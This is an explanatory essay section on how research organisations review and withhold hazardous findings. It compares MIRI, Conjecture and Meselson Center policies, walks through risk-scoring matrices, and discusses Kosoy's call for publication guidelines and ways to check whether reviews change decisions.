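The leader submits the first form with her proposal. She answers "maybe" to the question of whether the project might reveal a new hazard or make a known one worse. She then has to describe the information, who could misuse it, how bad the harm might be and how she would reduce the risk. She also lists the benefits, including those people would lose if nobody did the study. This usually takes less than half an hour.

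After management approves the project, the team completes the second form within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the halfway point, because by then it should know more about what it is likely to find. The team scores some answers from 1 to 5. Suppose its scores average 3 on the four questions about likelihood and 2 on the four about consequences. A further step converts these averages into "anchored" scores. If the anchored scores are also 3 and 2, a five-by-five matrix of probability and impact puts the project in the intermediate group.

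| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Proceed, but share the results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Don't do the research |

The team may therefore publish its average and its advice but should leave out the ranking. Before publication, it completes both forms again in case it has found something unexpected. If the project has moved into the high-risk group, only people such as health officials should see the results. If it has moved into the critical group, it is too late to advise against the research, and the managers would have to work out what to do with the knowledge, which is the problem Ines has now.

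The matrix is least useful for unlikely catastrophes. Its lowest score for likelihood combines two categories from American intelligence work, "almost no chance" and "very unlikely", which together cover probabilities up to 20%. Atanda and colleagues warn that a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can receive the same score. If the harm were a million deaths, the first would mean 100 expected deaths and the second 10,000. Atanda and colleagues recommend calculating the expected harm directly in such cases. Ines thinks publication would add about 0.1 percentage points of risk, so she would probably have to return to the calculation she started with.

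Averaging can also hide an extreme answer. Three scores of 1 and one score of 5 average 2, the same as four scores of 2. Unless the anchoring step corrects this, a reviewer should look at the separate answers as well as the final square.

The independent review entity only advises management, which makes the decision. Management convenes it when a hazard seems especially new, severe or hard to judge. It includes experts from inside and outside the organisation and can recommend full publication, publication with cuts, restricted access or no release. If a project's leader and her managers see no hazard, no outsider has to review the work.

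Researchers may avoid slow reviews, which is a good reason to let most projects through quickly. According to Atanda and colleagues, American government reviews of dangerous research have been so slow and opaque that few projects went through them. Partnership on AI, a non-profit made up of companies and other groups concerned with AI, similarly warns that researchers may avoid a review if it is too cumbersome. A compromise would be to send a small random sample of the projects marked "no hazard" to an outside expert, which would show how often leaders miss a hazard without delaying the other projects.

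### What the three policies leave out

| | MIRI, 2018 | Conjecture, 2022 | Meselson Center, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one person publish alone? | No, release takes an explicit decision | No, every project member must agree | No, management reviews the forms |
| Must an outsider see the material? | No | Only before publication, by a panel not yet in place | No, management decides whether to ask |
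| Is the policy public? | Yes, in outline | Yes, except for security measures | Yes |
| Must anyone reconsider a secret? | No date given | Quarterly review of rules and access lists only | Three checks during the project, none stated afterwards |

All three protect better against careless publication than against needless secrecy. A researcher who wants to publish has to persuade somebody, but once the group has decided to withhold a finding, nobody has to defend that decision again. The American rules on classified information guard more strictly against needless secrecy, since they require an end date for classification and let people with access challenge it.

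Partnership on AI suggests that researchers announce a date when they will reconsider whether to release something. They can also commit to releasing it on a fixed date, or when a stated event occurs, such as another group coming close to the same result. Ines could easily add the missing step by agreeing with a reviewer that he will ask her every January what has changed. If she can't give him a current reason for keeping the method private, she should start preparing to release it.

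### Where a researcher could get advice

In *Needed*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2020) asked for shared guidelines on which results to publish, whom to consult, and what to do with a result that seems too dangerous to publish. The guidelines would say whether its discoverer should show it to a small circle, who should be in that circle, whether secret tests are acceptable, and what precautions they require. Kosoy thought it unreasonable to expect every researcher to solve these problems alone. She said organisations might already have their own answers but, as far as she knew, weren't comparing them.

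One commenter advised talking to a few senior colleagues before publishing. The decision then rests with the least cautious organisation instead of the least cautious person. Suppose four organisations each have five researchers who know a result, and publishing it would be worth −1 in the earlier model of people acting alone. If all 20 researchers can publish independently, the chance that at least one will is 97%. If each organisation leaves the choice to one senior person, the chance of publication falls to 50%, and if each takes a majority vote, it falls to about 12%. These figures assume independent errors, but they show why agreement between organisations matters as well as discipline within them.

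Another commenter proposed a criterion that treats AI research as a race, in which work on safety has to reach one threshold before work on capability (what the systems can do) reaches another. Under this criterion, a researcher whose contribution is small should publish a result if it adds more safety per unit of capability than future research as a whole does.

Kosoy replied that the comparison has to include the researcher's own other work. Suppose everyone else adds 1 unit of safety and 10 of capability, while the researcher adds 5 of each. Together they add 6 and 15, a safety-to-capability ratio of 0.4. A new result worth 2 units of safety and 10 of capability has a ratio of 0.2, which is better than everyone else's 0.1, but publishing it would lower the combined ratio to 0.32. Nobody can measure research in such units, so the rule is mainly a reminder to compare a result with what would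 happen without it.

A commenter also doubted that anybody could write rules in advance for discoveries that are, almost by definition, unexpected. In response, Kosoy proposed judging a result by how original and practical it is, and by how much it contributes to the pieces still missing from a dangerous system. But guidelines that listed those pieces could themselves be dangerous, and if she kept them secret, fewer people could criticise or adopt them.

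They also disagreed about who should write the rules. One participant wanted the wider AI research community to help, since the rules would affect its work. Kosoy replied that this was the very community she wanted to withhold things from, and that she was asking only for guidance on her own research. She doesn't need anyone's permission to restrict her own work, but people who might be harmed by her silence still have a claim to be heard.

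*Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* proposes two more modest kinds of help for newcomers to biosecurity. One is a hotline that would let them text a trusted person when unsure. The other is a manual that explains what counts as hazardous, even if it leans towards caution, so that they don't avoid every difficult subject. The manual could describe kinds of hazard without giving dangerous examples. Nonlinear's *We summarized the top info hazard articles* does something similar when it distinguishes ideas from practical details, and malicious people from careless ones.

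A hotline would be quick, and one experienced adviser would probably catch many simple mistakes. But the adviser would gradually learn many dangerous ideas, and if she were too cautious or too relaxed, her error would affect everyone who called. Callers should be able to get a first answer without revealing the details, and a second opinion in difficult cases.

Partnership on AI suggests having a pool of experts review difficult cases under non-disclosure agreements. The pool would include technical specialists, social scientists and representatives of the communities at risk. Ines's institute is too small to maintain such a pool, but it and another institute could agree to review each other's withheld findings. Two careful outside reviewers would add only a small risk of a leak, which is worth accepting for the chance to discover that her method doesn't work.

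### Whether a review changes anything

When MIRI announced its policy, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, said the policy would at least generate data about the consequences of such a step, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). The three organisations' policy documents contain very little such data. Soares reported what researchers said about closed retreats. Conjecture published its rules before it had tried them for long. Atanda and colleagues tested their questions on invented scenarios and real RAND projects, but they don't report whether the answers changed anybody's plans.

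Outside review can change a decision. The American board's review of the bird flu papers led the authors and journals to agree to cuts and later to publish in full. But that was a public dispute involving two governments, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a manager reads a form that a colleague filled in.

An organisation could learn more about how often reviews change decisions by asking researchers to record, before each review, what they intend to publish, and comparing this with what they publish afterwards. It would need many cases, because even if reviews changed one decision in ten on average, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing no changes in 30 reviews. Atanda and colleagues suggest keeping internal logs and publishing totals or anonymous summaries, which would allow such a count without exposing the findings.

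However, a changed decision isn't necessarily a better one. The organisation could give the same invented findings to two separate panels and see how often they agree. If the panels disagree about what to publish, researchers have little reason to defer to either. The organisation could also review its real decisions after five years to see whether somebody else had found the same thing, whether a defence had appeared, and whether the original fear still made sense.
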